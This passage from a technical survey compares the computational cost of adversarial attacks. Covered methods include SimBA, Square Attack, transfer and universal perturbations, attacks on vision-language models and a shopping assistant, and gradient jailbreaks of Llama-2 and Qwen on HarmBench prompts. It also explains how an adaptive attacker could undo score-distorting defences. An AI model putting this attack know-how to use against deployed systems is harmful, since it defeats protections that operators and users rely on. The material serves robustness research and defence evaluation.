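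The attack results largely support Liu and colleagues' case for smaller spaces. Their paper cites work in which randomly chosen spaces were effective for training, but by the formula above, a random space doesn't make a single estimate more accurate. Their point about parallel computing applies better to attacks. The forward passes for different directions are independent, so many machines can run them at once, each returning one number and the random seed that generated its direction. This shortens the wait without reducing the total computation.

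Another proposed saving mostly fails for attacks. A training method that perturbs only the weights of a late layer can reuse the outputs of all earlier layers, but an attack perturbs the input, which changes the output of every layer. Language models are a partial exception, because an attacker who perturbs only the end of a prompt can reuse the hidden states of the earlier tokens.

Liu and colleagues focus mainly on training, which can involve billions of unknowns. They treat adversarial attacks as an easier case because having few coordinates limits both noise and queries. This fairly describes black-box attacks, where better estimators directly reduce the number of queries. A white-box attacker can save computation by using backpropagation instead. On CIFAR-10, one gradient estimate with a cosine similarity of 0.4 to the true gradient takes 586 forward passes, about as much computation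 as 290 steps of PGD with exact gradients.

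## Can an attack do without any gradient estimate?

Random search can make undefended classifiers misclassify nearly every image. The attacker proposes a change, runs the network once and keeps the change if the loss moves in the right direction. A single query can therefore advance the attack, whereas the gradient estimators of the previous section need many queries for each step. Random search needs little memory, but it takes far more computation than PGD.

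### SimBA

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) introduced SimBA, which tests one direction at a time. Each direction has length 1 and is orthogonal to the others, so no step undoes an earlier one.

```
δ = 0
p = probability of the correct label for x
while the classifier still gives the correct label:
    pick an unused direction q at random
    for step in (+s, −s):
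        p_new = probability of the correct label for x + δ + step·q
        if p_new < p:
            δ = δ + step·q
            p = p_new
            go on to the next direction
```

Suppose p is 0.90. If adding s·q gives 0.91, the attack rejects the change and tries subtracting s·q instead. If subtracting gives 0.88, the attack keeps the change, having used two queries. It needs only one query when adding lowers p. The average was between 1.4 and 1.5 queries. After T accepted steps, δ has an ℓ2 norm of exactly s√T. With the step size of 0.2 that Guo and colleagues used, 400 accepted steps give a norm of 4.

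In pixel space, q changes one colour value of one pixel. In frequency space, q is a cosine wave spread over the whole image, and the attack starts with the lowest eighth of the frequencies. If the loss were linear, either adding or subtracting q would always lower p. On ResNet-50, this held for 98% of frequency directions but only 73% of pixel directions.

| SimBA on ResNet-50, 1,000 ImageNet images | Success rate | Mean queries | Median queries | Mean ℓ2 norm |
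|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel directions | 98.6% | 1,665 | 944 | 3.98 |
| Frequency directions | 97.8% | 1,283 | 582 | 3.06 |

The means are well above the medians because a few images take thousands of queries. Guo and colleagues also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service, on 50 images. SimBA removed the top three labels from about 70% of them within 5,000 calls, which cost $7.50 per image at the time.

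SimBA collects some gradient information, because each test shows the sign of the slope along q. For a linear loss with Gaussian gradient coordinates, N queries would give a perturbation whose cosine similarity to the gradient is about 0.65√(N/d). Two-sided NES would reach 0.71√(N/d), so SimBA's advantage can't come from finding a better direction. SimBA responds to each result immediately and can stop as soon as the label changes. In Guo and colleagues' comparison, NES needed 17 times as many queries, but part of that gap may come from NES's default settings, which suit an ℓ∞ budget rather than an ℓ2 one.

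### Square Attack

*Square Attack* (2019) changes a square of pixels at once and always uses the full perturbation budget. It minimises the margin, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class.

```
fill δ with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each colour at +ε or −ε at random
m = margin for x + δ
while m > 0 and queries remain:
    h = side length from the schedule
    pick an h × h square at a random position
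    δ_new = δ, with each colour in the square set to +ε or −ε at random
    m_new = margin for x + δ_new
    if m_new < m:
        δ = δ_new
        m = m_new
```

If the first squares cover 5% of a 224 by 224 image, they are 50 pixels wide. The schedule halves their area after 10, 50 and 200 steps, which gives widths of 35, 25 and 18 pixels. It then continues halving the area at longer and longer intervals. Large squares make fast progress early on, before smaller ones make finer corrections.

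A short example run uses a 4 by 4 greyscale image with ε = 0.1 and a margin of 1.3. Brightening a pixel by 0.1 raises the margin by 0.1 if the pixel is in the top-left quarter and lowers it by 0.1 otherwise.

| Query | Change tested | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Columns at +0.1, −0.1, +0.1, +0.1 | 0.5 | Starting point |
| 2 | Top-left 2 by 2 square set to +0.1 | 0.9 | Rejected |
| 3 | Bottom-left 2 by 2 square set to +0.1 | 0.1 | Kept |
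| 4 | Top-left pixel set to −0.1 | −0.1 | The label changes |

Like FGSM, Square Attack sets every change to +ε or −ε, where a linear loss reaches its maximum. Strong gradient attacks also end up near these extremes. In *GreedyPixel*, Wang, Chang and colleagues (2025) examined 1,000 adversarial examples from AutoAttack, which includes Square Attack, and found that 70% of the changes were at ±ε.

Squares, like the coarse patterns used in gradient estimation, work better because neighbouring pixels have similar gradients. Changing a 50 by 50 square would typically shift the loss about 50 times as much as changing one pixel if the gradient's signs were random from pixel to pixel, and 2,500 times as much if all the signs agreed.

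*Square Attack* also links the square shape to convolutional filters, which compute each output from a small window of the image. A 3 by 3 filter has 16 positions inside a 6 by 6 square where the attack changes every pixel it covers. A 3 by 12 rectangle has the same area but only 10 such positions, and 36 scattered pixels usually don't fill the filter's window anywhere.

The attack also works outside convolutional networks. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) reports a 97.9% success rate on the transformer ViT-B/16 with at most 1,000 queries.

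*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) reports results for several black-box attacks on ResNet-50 with ε = 0.05. Square Attack succeeded on every image and took 74 queries on average. SignHunter averaged 314 queries, Bandits 428 and NES 1,406, all with success rates above 99%. In Square Attack's original schedule, the squares are still 25 pixels wide at 74 queries, so a typical attack ends before making fine corrections.

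### How close does search come to PGD?

At ε = 0.05, Square Attack succeeds so often on an undefended model that PGD could hardly do better. Wang and colleagues made a harder comparison at ε = 4/255, using APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD in AutoAttack. Their attack, GreedyPixel, visits one pixel at a time and tests all eight ways of shifting its three colour values by ±ε. It keeps the best of the eight if that change lowers the margin.

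| Classifier | APGD | GreedyPixel, at most 20,000 queries | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | 1,997 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 100% | 84.7% | 6,662 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 99.9% | 60.0% | 13,152 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 100% | 37.8% | 16,096 |

The gap on ImageNet is mostly due to the query limit. At eight queries per pixel, 20,000 queries cover only 2,500 of the 50,176 pixels. With a limit of 400,000, GreedyPixel succeeded on 99.9% of images against ResNet-50, using 23,003 queries on average. With 20,000 queries per image, it slightly outperformed APGD on three adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models and came within half a percentage point of AutoAttack.

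GreedyPixel uses a gradient from a different model, but only to decide which pixels to visit first. Visiting pixels in random order reduced the success rate on ResNet-50 from 60.0% to 54.9%. Ordering them by the attacked model's own gradient raised it to 86.1%, so even one backward pass on the attacked model helps as much as thousands of queries.

Wang and colleagues also claim that after one pass over the image, no change to a single pixel could lower the loss further. That doesn't follow, because later changes can alter the best setting for a pixel the attack has already visited.

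### Sparse changes and visible strokes

Random search can beat gradient attacks when the budget limits the number of changed pixels instead of the size of each change. *Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) reports that its random search outperformed every white-box attack tested in this setting, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. This is likely because each chosen pixel may change completely, so a gradient at the original image predicts the result poorly.

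*STROKE* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) draws thin, visible coloured rectangles on the image, choosing the best of 25 random candidates each time. Once the rectangles cover about 1% or 2% of the image, averaged over the batch, the attack tries replacing old ones with better ones. The table shows results on ResNet-50 at the 2% setting, with a limit of 10,000 queries.

| Attack | Success rate | Mean queries | Seconds per image |
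|---|---|---|---|
| STROKE | 98.4% | 796 | 0.22 |
| IMPACT (several irregular patches) | 95.8% | 839 | 22.53 |
| Patch-RS (one patch, from Sparse-RS) | 92.4% | 1,557 | 0.77 |

These means count each failed attack as 10,000 queries, so STROKE's successful attacks averaged about 650. IMPACT took 100 times as long as STROKE for almost the same number of queries, because it does much more computation between queries.

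### Queries as PGD steps

If each PGD step counts as two forward passes, PGD-10 takes about as much computation as 20 queries, and PGD-100 about as much as 200. The next table converts mean query counts into PGD steps on the same network.

| Attack | Classifier | Mean queries | Equivalent PGD steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack, ε = 0.05 | ResNet-50 | 74 | 37 |
| Square Attack, ε = 0.05 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 115 | 58 |
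| STROKE, 2% of the image | ResNet-50 | 796 | 398 |
| SimBA, frequency directions | ResNet-50 | 1,283 | 642 |
| GreedyPixel, ε = 4/255 | WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 1,997 | 999 |
| GreedyPixel, ε = 4/255, limit of 400,000 | ResNet-50 | 23,003 | 11,502 |

Only Square Attack needs less computation than PGD-100, and even it needs several times as much as PGD-10. The comparison favours random search, because its queries are counted only up to the first success, while all ten steps of PGD-10 are counted. With ε = 0.05, a single gradient step is often enough to fool an ordinary ImageNet classifier.

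Random search saves memory because it stores only the current image and one loss value between forward passes. An attacker can use this memory to process more images at once, but that doesn't reduce the number of operations. Square Attack can't run its queries for a single image in parallel without a change to the method, because each proposal depends on whether the attack kept the previous one.

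### Attacks that see only the label

If a service returns only the predicted label, the attacker can't tell whether a small change helped, because the label stays the same until the image crosses a decision boundary. The Boundary Attack therefore starts from an image that the model already misclassifies and moves it towards the original in small random steps, rejecting any that restore the correct label. HopSkipJump finds a point on the boundary by binary search, then tests random points around it to estimate which way the boundary faces. Both methods need many queries because the attacker learns from each one only which side of the boundary a point is on. Guo and colleagues list a mean of 123,407 queries for the Boundary Attack on ResNet-50, about 74 times as many as SimBA needed with pixel directions.

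### Defences that alter the scores

A service can mislead query attacks by changing the scores it returns while keeping the predicted label. Dashtbani and colleagues multiply the logits by a new random number for every query. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) distorts the margin with a fixed zigzag function. Javeri and colleagues adjust the probabilities so that the apparent gradient points away from the true one. None of these defences stops a label-only attack, and an attacker who has the model's weights can run the model without the defences.

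The table gives Square Attack's success rates at ε = 0.05. Query limits and models differ between rows, so the rows don't show which defence is best.

| Defence | Classifier | No defence | Defended, standard attack | Defended, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Logit Scaling, factors from 0.5 to 10 | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 100% | 40.5% | 55.5% |
| Dashed Line Defense | WideResNet-50, ImageNet | 98.4% | 27.7% | 39.1% |
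| Gradient confusion | ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 97.9% | 33.8% | 30.1% |

Many of the attacks that still succeed probably depend little on the search. Square Attack succeeded on 48.5% of images on ResNet-50 with scaling factors from 0.5 to 1,000, with a mean of only 14 queries. The random stripes or the first few squares must have changed the predicted label for most of those images, and altering the scores can't prevent that.

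Dashtbani and colleagues tested an adaptive attack that averages ten queries for each proposal. On ResNet-18, this raised the success rate from 40.5% to 55.5% and the mean number of queries from 47 to 5,164. The test doesn't cover another possible attack, which needs only one query per proposal. An attacker who receives the scaled logits, as the paper assumes, could minimise a ratio of logit differences instead of the margin. For logits of 6, 2 and 0, the ratio is (6 − 2)/(6 − 0), or 2/3, whatever the scaling factor. It falls to zero as the second-highest logit approaches the highest.

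The Dashed Line Defense divides margins into intervals of length τ. Within each interval, it switches back and forth between two formulas. Let r be the distance of the true margin from the bottom of its interval. The displayed distance is then

upper branch: hτ + (1 − h)r

lower branch: hτ − hr

With the paper's settings of τ = 6 and h = 0.3, a true margin of 5 appears as 0.3, while a true margin of 2.1 appears as 1.17. An attacker at a true margin of 5 would therefore reject a move to 2.1.

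Fu and colleagues tested three adaptive tactics. One reverses direction when progress stops, and the other two sometimes accept a candidate that looks worse. Simulated annealing, the most successful of the three, accepts such candidates less often as the attack goes on. The defended WideResNet-50 kept 60.9% accuracy against it, but the undefended one kept 58.1%, so the defended model's accuracy is due more to the weakness of the attack than to the defence.

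The tests also leave out an attacker who knows τ and h. The upper branch always gives values above hτ and the lower branch gives values at or below it, so this attacker can tell which branch produced a displayed margin and then solve for r. For example, a displayed margin of 0.3 gives r = (1.8 − 0.3)/0.3 = 5, the true value.

Gradient confusion is harder for an outside attacker to undo, because the distortion depends on the model's own derivatives. Javeri and colleagues tested it against two adaptive attacks designed for other defences, and both did worse than the standard attack. One averages the answers to ten identical queries, which doesn't help because the defence always gives the same answer for the same image. The other reverses direction when it gets stuck. The defence remains untested against an attack designed for it.

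It is also unclear how much computation the defence adds. Javeri and colleagues report about 15% more inference time, but the defence needs derivatives of the logits with respect to the input, and a single backward pass to compute them would roughly double the computation per query.

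## Can the cost be paid once, before the attack?

An attacker can run backpropagation in advance and reuse the result. A universal perturbation is one fixed change that the attacker adds to every input. A generator network turns each input into a perturbation in one forward pass. Both save computation on each example. A transfer attack computes gradients on a substitute model, called the surrogate, instead of the target. This usually doesn't save computation, because the attacker still runs backpropagation on the surrogate for every input. Transfer attacks are useful mainly because they don't require the target's weights.

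| Method | Work in advance | Work per example |
|---|---|---|
| Universal perturbation | Gradients over a set of training inputs | One addition |
| Generator network | Training the generator, usually with gradients from the target | One forward pass of the generator |
| Transfer attack | Training or downloading a surrogate | A gradient attack on the surrogate |

### One perturbation for every input

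Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that a single small perturbation can make an image classifier mislabel most natural images. They look for a vector v that meets two conditions:

‖v‖ ≤ ε

P(label of x + v differs from label of x) ≥ r

where r is the desired fooling rate. The algorithm goes through a set of training images. Whenever x + v keeps its original label, DeepFool finds the smallest extra change that alters it. The algorithm adds that change to v and projects v back into the budget. It makes several passes over the images.

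According to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision*, universal perturbations limited to 4% of the image's norm fooled leading classifiers on about 80% of images or more, and about 2,000 training images were enough to fool them on 50%. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also compared perturbations of equal norm. The universal perturbation fooled the classifier on 85% of images, while the alternatives, including random noise and an FGSM perturbation, fooled it on at most 45%.

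The linear approximation gives a measure of what a shared perturbation loses. If the inputs have gradients g₁ to gₙ, the best shared ℓ∞ step is ε · sign(g₁ + … + gₙ), and its total first-order gain is

ε‖g₁ + … + gₙ‖₁

Separate FGSM steps would gain a total of ε(‖g₁‖₁ + … + ‖gₙ‖₁). For two inputs with gradients (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and (0.3, 0.4, 0.1), and ε = 0.1, separate steps gain 0.08 each, or 0.16 in total. The shared step is (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), which gains 0.04 on the first input and 0.08 on the second, or 75% of that total.

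If the gradients of n inputs were independent Gaussian vectors, the shared step would keep only about 1/√n of the gain, or 2% for 2,000 images. Universal perturbations therefore depend on the network being sensitive to the same directions on many images. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute these shared directions to correlations between different parts of the decision boundary. *Understanding Adversarial Examples From the Mutual Influence of Images* (2020) describes the perturbation as containing the dominant features and the image as acting like noise.

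A recent version attacks models that match images with captions. Zhang, Bai and Huang (2026), in *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, choose δ to maximise

Σ [D(f(x + δ), f(x)) + D(f(x + δ), h(y))]

where f encodes an image, h encodes its caption y, and D measures how far apart two encodings are. They train δ with 100 rounds of PGD at ε = 12/255, which took 553 seconds on an L40S GPU with their preferred settings. The attack also replaces one word in each caption with a word from a fixed list.

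The next table gives success rates for a perturbation trained on one version of CLIP, a widely used image-text model. An attack succeeds if the correct caption no longer ranks first for the image.

| Target | Both changes | Image perturbation only | Word replacement only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 (used for training) | 90.6% | 80.5% | 36.3% |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | 76.6% | 67.4% | 40.5% |
| TCL | 52.4% | 24.3% | 35.3% |
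| ALBEF | 41.0% | 20.3% | 22.7% |

The image perturbation loses three quarters of its success against ALBEF, and much of the remaining effect comes from the replaced word. The attack behind these figures also needs some computation for each example, because it searches each caption for the most important word. Replacing a random word avoids that computation but lowers the combined rate on ALBEF to 32.2%.

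Zhang and colleagues say that perturbations fitted to each sample are generally more effective, but they compare their method only with other universal attacks. Their results therefore don't show how much less often it succeeds than PGD run on each image.

### Networks that produce perturbations

In *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, Baluja and Fischer (2017) trained a network to produce adversarial examples directly. They trained it to make the target model choose a particular wrong class while keeping the model's other outputs close to their original values. Kurakin and colleagues noted that a small enough generator could be faster than FGSM. According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), the early generators were poor at fooling other models unless they had been trained against several at once.

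Later generators differ mainly in their training loss. *NAT* (2025) reports that GAP, an early generator, maximised cross-entropy, while most of its successors push the target's internal representation of an image away from that of the original. NAT targets individual channels within a layer.

Baronov, Vorobev and colleagues (2026), in *GENADA*, provide a direct comparison with FGSM and I-FGSM. They attack classifiers that sort time series into two classes. The generator G has weights θ, which training chooses to minimise the average of

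L(f(x + ε · tanh(G(x))), wrong label)

The tanh function keeps every change within ε and has a slope that training can use. After training, the attack replaces tanh with the sign function, so every coordinate moves by exactly ε. An iterative version applies the generator repeatedly in smaller steps.

Like gradient prediction, this method learns a direction from past examples. But it trains on the loss at the perturbed point instead of the gradient at the original one, so it doesn't depend on the linear approximation. Baronov and colleagues describe their setting as black-box, although training requires differentiating the target model.

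The table gives the share of inputs on which the target changed its answer.

| Dataset | Target | FGSM | I-FGSM, 10 steps | GENADA | GENADA, iterative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PowerCons | LSTM | 36.1% | 11.3% | 18.5% | 67.4% |
| PowerCons | PatchTST | 38.2% | 67.4% | 66.1% | 57.2% |
| PowerCons | ResCNN | 38.2% | 88.7% | 45.6% | 74.4% |
| GunPoint | LSTM | 53.3% | 82.0% | 71.3% | 77.3% |
| GunPoint | PatchTST | 87.6% | 96.9% | 77.3% | 90.7% |
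| GunPoint | ResCNN | 6.4% | 98.9% | 87.3% | 77.3% |
| Strawberry | LSTM | 82.4% | 87.3% | 78.9% | 75.7% |
| Strawberry | PatchTST | 62.9% | 89.3% | 95.1% | 90.0% |
| Strawberry | ResCNN | 22.7% | 96.9% | 97.3% | 53.0% |

The one-step generator averages 71%, compared with 48% for FGSM and 80% for I-FGSM. It beats FGSM on six of the nine targets and I-FGSM on three. The generator results are somewhat inflated, because each is the best among several architectures. The I-FGSM result on the first target looks wrong, since ten steps should rarely do so much worse than one. The series have at most 235 values and two classes, so the results may not hold for photographs.

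Baronov and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the generator falls short of the best possible perturbation. But the proof assumes that some setting of the generator comes arbitrarily close to the best perturbation for every input, and whether such a setting exists is much of what an attacker would want to know.

### When a generator pays for itself

The GENADA generators use the same kinds of architecture as the targets. If a generator is also the same size as its target, making each example takes as much computation as one forward pass through the target, compared with about two for FGSM and 20 for ten-step I-FGSM.

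Training costs much more. Each training example needs a forward pass and an input gradient through the target (two forward passes' worth), plus a forward pass and a full backward pass through the generator (three). Strawberry has 613 training series, and Baronov and colleagues report that training typically levelled off within 10 to 100 epochs. At 100 epochs, the total is

613 × 100 × 5 = 306,500 forward passes

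The generator saves one pass per example compared with FGSM, so by the same break-even formula as for gradient predictors, it makes up for its training computation after 306,500 examples. Compared with I-FGSM, it saves 19 passes per example and breaks even after about 16,100. If training levels off after 10 epochs, the break-even points fall to about 30,700 and 1,610. The Strawberry test set has 370 series, fewer than any of these break-even points.

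Distillation reduces the number of gradients the attacker needs from the target. Baronov and colleagues run I-FGSM once on each training series, save the perturbations, and train the generator to reproduce them by minimising the squared error. With ten steps per series, this takes 6,130 gradients from the target, while training the generator directly for 100 epochs takes 61,300. The best distilled generators nearly matched I-FGSM on Strawberry, and one architecture beat it on two targets. Distillation worked less well on the smaller datasets.

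### Gradients from another model

A transfer attack maximises the surrogate's loss instead of the target's, within the same perturbation budget. The attacker typically runs PGD on the surrogate and sends the finished example to the target. Kurakin and colleagues report that the share of examples that also fool the target ranges from a few percent to almost 100%.

In *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025) try to raise that share by averaging gradients. At each of ten steps, their attack, GGS, computes 20 gradients at points near the current image. It picks each point by moving a random distance along the signs of the previous gradient. They aim to reach a region where the loss is high and fairly flat, so that success depends less on the surrogate's exact decision boundary.

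They tested it on 1,000 ImageNet-style images with ε = 16/255, twice the usual perturbation limit. The table compares attacks on the transformer ViT-B. GRA, PGN and RAP are earlier transfer attacks. The last column is speed multiplied by success rate.

| Attack | Source of gradients | Images per second | GPU memory | ASR on ViT-B | Successes per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | ViT-B itself | 27.0 | 5.5 GB | 100% | 27.0 |
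| MI-FGSM | ResNet-50 | 43.5 | 8.4 GB | 11.8% | 5.1 |
| GGS | ResNet-50 | 4.9 | 8.8 GB | 60.2% | 2.9 |
| GRA | ResNet-50 | 4.7 | 8.8 GB | 45.3% | 2.1 |
| PGN | ResNet-50 | 2.5 | 8.9 GB | 49.7% | 1.2 |
| RAP | ResNet-50 | 0.25 | 21.3 GB | 22.2% | 0.06 |

GGS succeeds five times as often as MI-FGSM and uses almost the same amount of memory, but it takes nine times as long. Memory use depends on batch size, which was 64 for most attacks on ResNet-50, 32 for ViT-B and 16 for RAP. An attacker with access to ViT-B's weights would do far better by either measure with the exact gradient. The gap is even wider for targeted attacks, where MI-FGSM succeeds on 99.9% of images using ViT-B's own gradients and GGS succeeds on 3.4% using ResNet-50's.

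Models similar to the surrogate are easier to fool. GGS examples from ResNet-50 fooled DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, 95.9% of the time. Using three surrogates together raised the rate on PiT-B, a second transformer, from 81.0% to 94.6%. The three-surrogate examples also reduced average accuracy from 79.2% to 47.5% across five commercial language models that accept images, though newer models have since replaced these five.

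Transfer can also fail on most images. In *ARMOR++* (2026), a PGD attack on deepfake detectors succeeded on every image against the surrogate but on only 14.9% against the target. Published success rates may also overstate what real attackers can achieve. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (2025) points out that most evaluations assume the attacker knows the target's training data and list of labels.

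### What a surrogate costs

An attacker can use a public model without training it, but training a special surrogate can take a lot of computation. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) reports that an attack called CSA needs four surrogates, each taking 69.6 hours to prepare on an RTX 4090 server. The total is 278 hours, which averages about 17 minutes per image over 1,000 images, or one second per image over a million.

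A crude surrogate can be enough. In *Towards Lightweight Black-Box Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-18 on 1,000 images instead of the full ImageNet training set. That is too little data to produce a good classifier, but the early layers, which detect simple patterns, turn out much the same as they would with the full set. The attack therefore perturbs an image until its early-layer features resemble those of an image from another class. An improved version, ETF, allows for errors in the surrogate by also making the attack work under the worst small disturbance of those features.

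| Attack | Surrogate's training data | Average accuracy of seven targets |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67.0% |
| PGD on the whole surrogate | 1,000 images | 50.3% |
| PGD on early layers | 1,000 images | 26.7% |
| PGD on early layers, with ETF | 1,000 images | 17.4% |
| PGD on the whole surrogate | All of ImageNet | 14.3% |
| AutoAttack on the target itself | – | 0% |

An attacker who can query the target could skip the surrogate and use the estimators or random search described earlier. Kurakin and colleagues expect these methods to be better when the attacker needs only a few examples, because a surrogate takes a lot of work up front, however few examples are needed.

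*Visual Inception* (Qian, 2026) found that transfer worked better than querying against a simulated shopping assistant. The assistant stores images that users upload and consults them when recommending products, and the attacker perturbs an image to influence later recommendations. A transfer attack using several public image encoders made no queries, succeeded in 71.3% of cases and took 2.1 minutes. An NES attack with 1,000 queries succeeded in 58.3% and took 45.2 minutes. With 5,000 queries, it succeeded in 64.7% and took about three and a half hours.

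However, Qian measured the transfer result under a separate protocol, so the 13-point difference doesn't show how much better transfer would do under the same conditions. The difference in time is still large enough to matter. In another of Qian's tests, perturbations made for one encoder succeeded 81.2% of the time on that encoder and 68.8% on the others.

### When the target changes

FGSM computes a new gradient for the current input and the current weights. A universal perturbation is the same for every input. A generator adapts its perturbation to each input, but only as well as its training allows. A transfer attack also fits the perturbation to the input, but uses the surrogate's decision boundary instead of the target's.

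An update to the target can weaken all three. Niu and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much, because their targets include versions of Inception v3 trained on adversarial examples. MI-FGSM examples made on the ordinary Inception v3 fooled that model 100% of the time, but they fooled one of the adversarially trained versions only 34.3% of the time. For GGS examples, the rate fell from 100% to 70.0%. A routine update that isn't meant to improve robustness would probably have a smaller effect.

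The attacker can repeat the preparation after each model update, but this takes more computation each time. In the Strawberry example, a generator trained for 100 epochs would have to attack about 16,100 series between updates to take less computation than I-FGSM. During adversarial training, the weights change after every batch, so a perturbation or generator prepared in advance would soon be out of date unless it trained alongside the model.

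## When is a fast but weaker attack worth using?

A fast, weak attack is useful when there are many inputs to attack and success on any of them is enough. It can also be good enough for adversarial training. It is a poor way to measure robustness, because each failed attack makes the model look safer than it may be.

### Measuring robustness

A robustness test is meant to establish whether any perturbation within the budget fools the model, but it shows only whether a particular attack found one. Uesato and colleagues call the difference the model's obscurity to that attack. Let R be the average, over all inputs, of the highest loss within the budget, and R_A the average loss that attack A reaches. Then

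obscurity to A = R − R_A

Since R_A can't exceed R, a weak attack can only make the model look more robust than it is. Testing more images reduces the random error in R_A but leaves the gap between R_A and R unchanged.

Accuracy can be much higher under a fast attack than under a stronger one. Teymourian and colleagues trained classifiers on PathMNIST, a set of medical images, using a one-step method called N-FGSM. Average accuracy was 55.4% under FGSM, 18.8% under PGD-10 and 1.9% under AutoAttack.

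A weak attack can also rank models in the wrong order. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) compared over twenty methods of fast adversarial training on the same networks. Under PGD-10, a method called ELLE had 50.7% accuracy and ordinary PGD training had 48.4%, but under AutoAttack ELLE had only 32.5% and PGD training had 44.3%. ELLE's three runs differed so much under AutoAttack that at least one had probably lost nearly all its robustness, yet ELLE's average accuracy under PGD-50 was still 47.2%.

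Published defences have often had this problem. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 defended models and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) advises against ever using FGSM as the only attack. It also lists checks that can reveal a faulty attack. Iterative attacks should beat one-step attacks, a larger budget should raise the success rate, and a very large one should reduce accuracy to random guessing. Predicted gradients fail the first check on Llama-2-7B, where one step and ten steps both succeed on 15.4% of prompts. With exact gradients, the extra steps raise the rate from 18.6% to 49.3%, so the lack of improvement comes from the attack, not the model.

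One adversarial example proves that the model is vulnerable on that input, however weak the attack that found it. A fast attack can therefore refute a claim of robustness but can't support one.

A weak attack can also improve a test that includes stronger ones. Carlini and colleagues recommend counting an input as robust only if every attack fails on it. Suppose attack A succeeds on images 1 to 4 out of ten, and attack B succeeds on images 4 to 6. Attack A alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%, but the two together give 40%. Adding a weak attack can only bring the measured accuracy closer to the true value, although it takes extra running time.

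### When gradients mislead

Some defences leave a model vulnerable to adversarial examples but make the gradient useless for finding them, for example by making it vanish or adding noise to it. This is called gradient masking, and a gradient-free attack can be stronger than PGD against a defence that relies on it.

Before classifying an image, PixelDefend changes each colour value by up to 16 levels to make the image more probable according to a generative model. Backpropagating through this long procedure produces vanishing gradients, so the strongest attack in the original evaluation was an FGSM attack on the undefended network, transferred to the defended one. When Uesato and colleagues repeated that test on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8 on the 0–255 scale, accuracy was 75%. It fell to 10% when they attacked the whole system with SPSA, which estimates gradients from the system's outputs.

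Checkpointing wouldn't have solved this problem, because the exact gradient was itself of little use.

PixelDefend is not a reason to use fast attacks either. SPSA needs many evaluations, and each one includes the purification procedure. Uesato and colleagues warn that a longer attack might find more adversarial examples. Gradient masking would also affect methods that fit a predictor to exact gradients or reuse old ones.

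Evaluators sometimes overlook a gradient that works well. The High-level Guided Denoiser, which won a 2017 competition for defences, cleans an image with a neural network before classifying it. Its accuracy on ImageNet was 75% under a transfer attack with ε = 2. The denoiser is differentiable, so Uesato and colleagues ran PGD through the denoiser and classifier together, which reduced accuracy to 0%.

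Carlini and colleagues use gradient-free attacks mainly to detect gradient masking. These attacks should almost always do worse than gradient attacks, both on average and on individual images, so a gradient-free attack that does better is strong evidence of masking. Even a well-established training method such as TRADES may need this check, since *Auto-ART* cites work that found masking in it under certain batch sizes, learning rates and penalty weights. The check is less reliable for models that add randomness to their outputs, because the randomness can defeat gradient-free attacks too.

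If the gradient fails because of rounding, changing the loss function may be enough. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes a loss called MIFPE, designed to reduce the effect of floating-point errors on gradient attacks.

### A fixed list of prompts

An attacker with a fixed list of prompts could run a fast attack first, then use PGD-10 only on the prompts where the fast attack failed. The last two rows of the table show how long this would take. The table's times are calculated from the speeds and success rates that Ciosek and colleagues measured on Qwen2.5-3B, applied to its 294 HarmBench prompts.

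| Attack | Time | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted FGSM | 4 s | 34 |
| Exact FGSM | 47 s | 72 |
| Exact PGD-10 | 490 s | 212 |
| Predicted FGSM, then exact PGD-10 | 437 s | at least 212 |
| Exact FGSM, then exact PGD-10 | 417 s | at least 212 |

The calculation assumes that PGD-10 runs at the same speed on the remaining prompts and that checking a result takes no time. PGD-10's speed is rounded to 0.6 prompts per second, so its total time could be off by about 40 seconds either way.

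Running predicted FGSM first saves 53 seconds, but fitting the predictor takes roughly 160 to 260 seconds, if the times measured for FGM also apply to FGSM. The total is then about 600 to 700 seconds, longer than running PGD-10 on every prompt. In general, an attack with success rate s and time t per prompt saves, when it runs before a slower attack that takes time T,

s · T − t

seconds per prompt. For predicted FGSM this is 0.18 seconds, so the list would need about 900 to 1,450 prompts to recover the fitting time.

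Exact FGSM saves 0.25 seconds per prompt and needs no fitting. It is slower but succeeds more often, so fewer PGD-10 runs are needed, which more than makes up for the lost time. At these rates, it is the better first attack for a list of any length.

Checking reduces both savings, because the attacker has to check every example from the first attack before deciding where to run PGD-10. The saving from predicted FGSM disappears if each check takes more than 0.2 seconds, even if the fitting time isn't counted. For exact FGSM, the limit is about 0.33 seconds.

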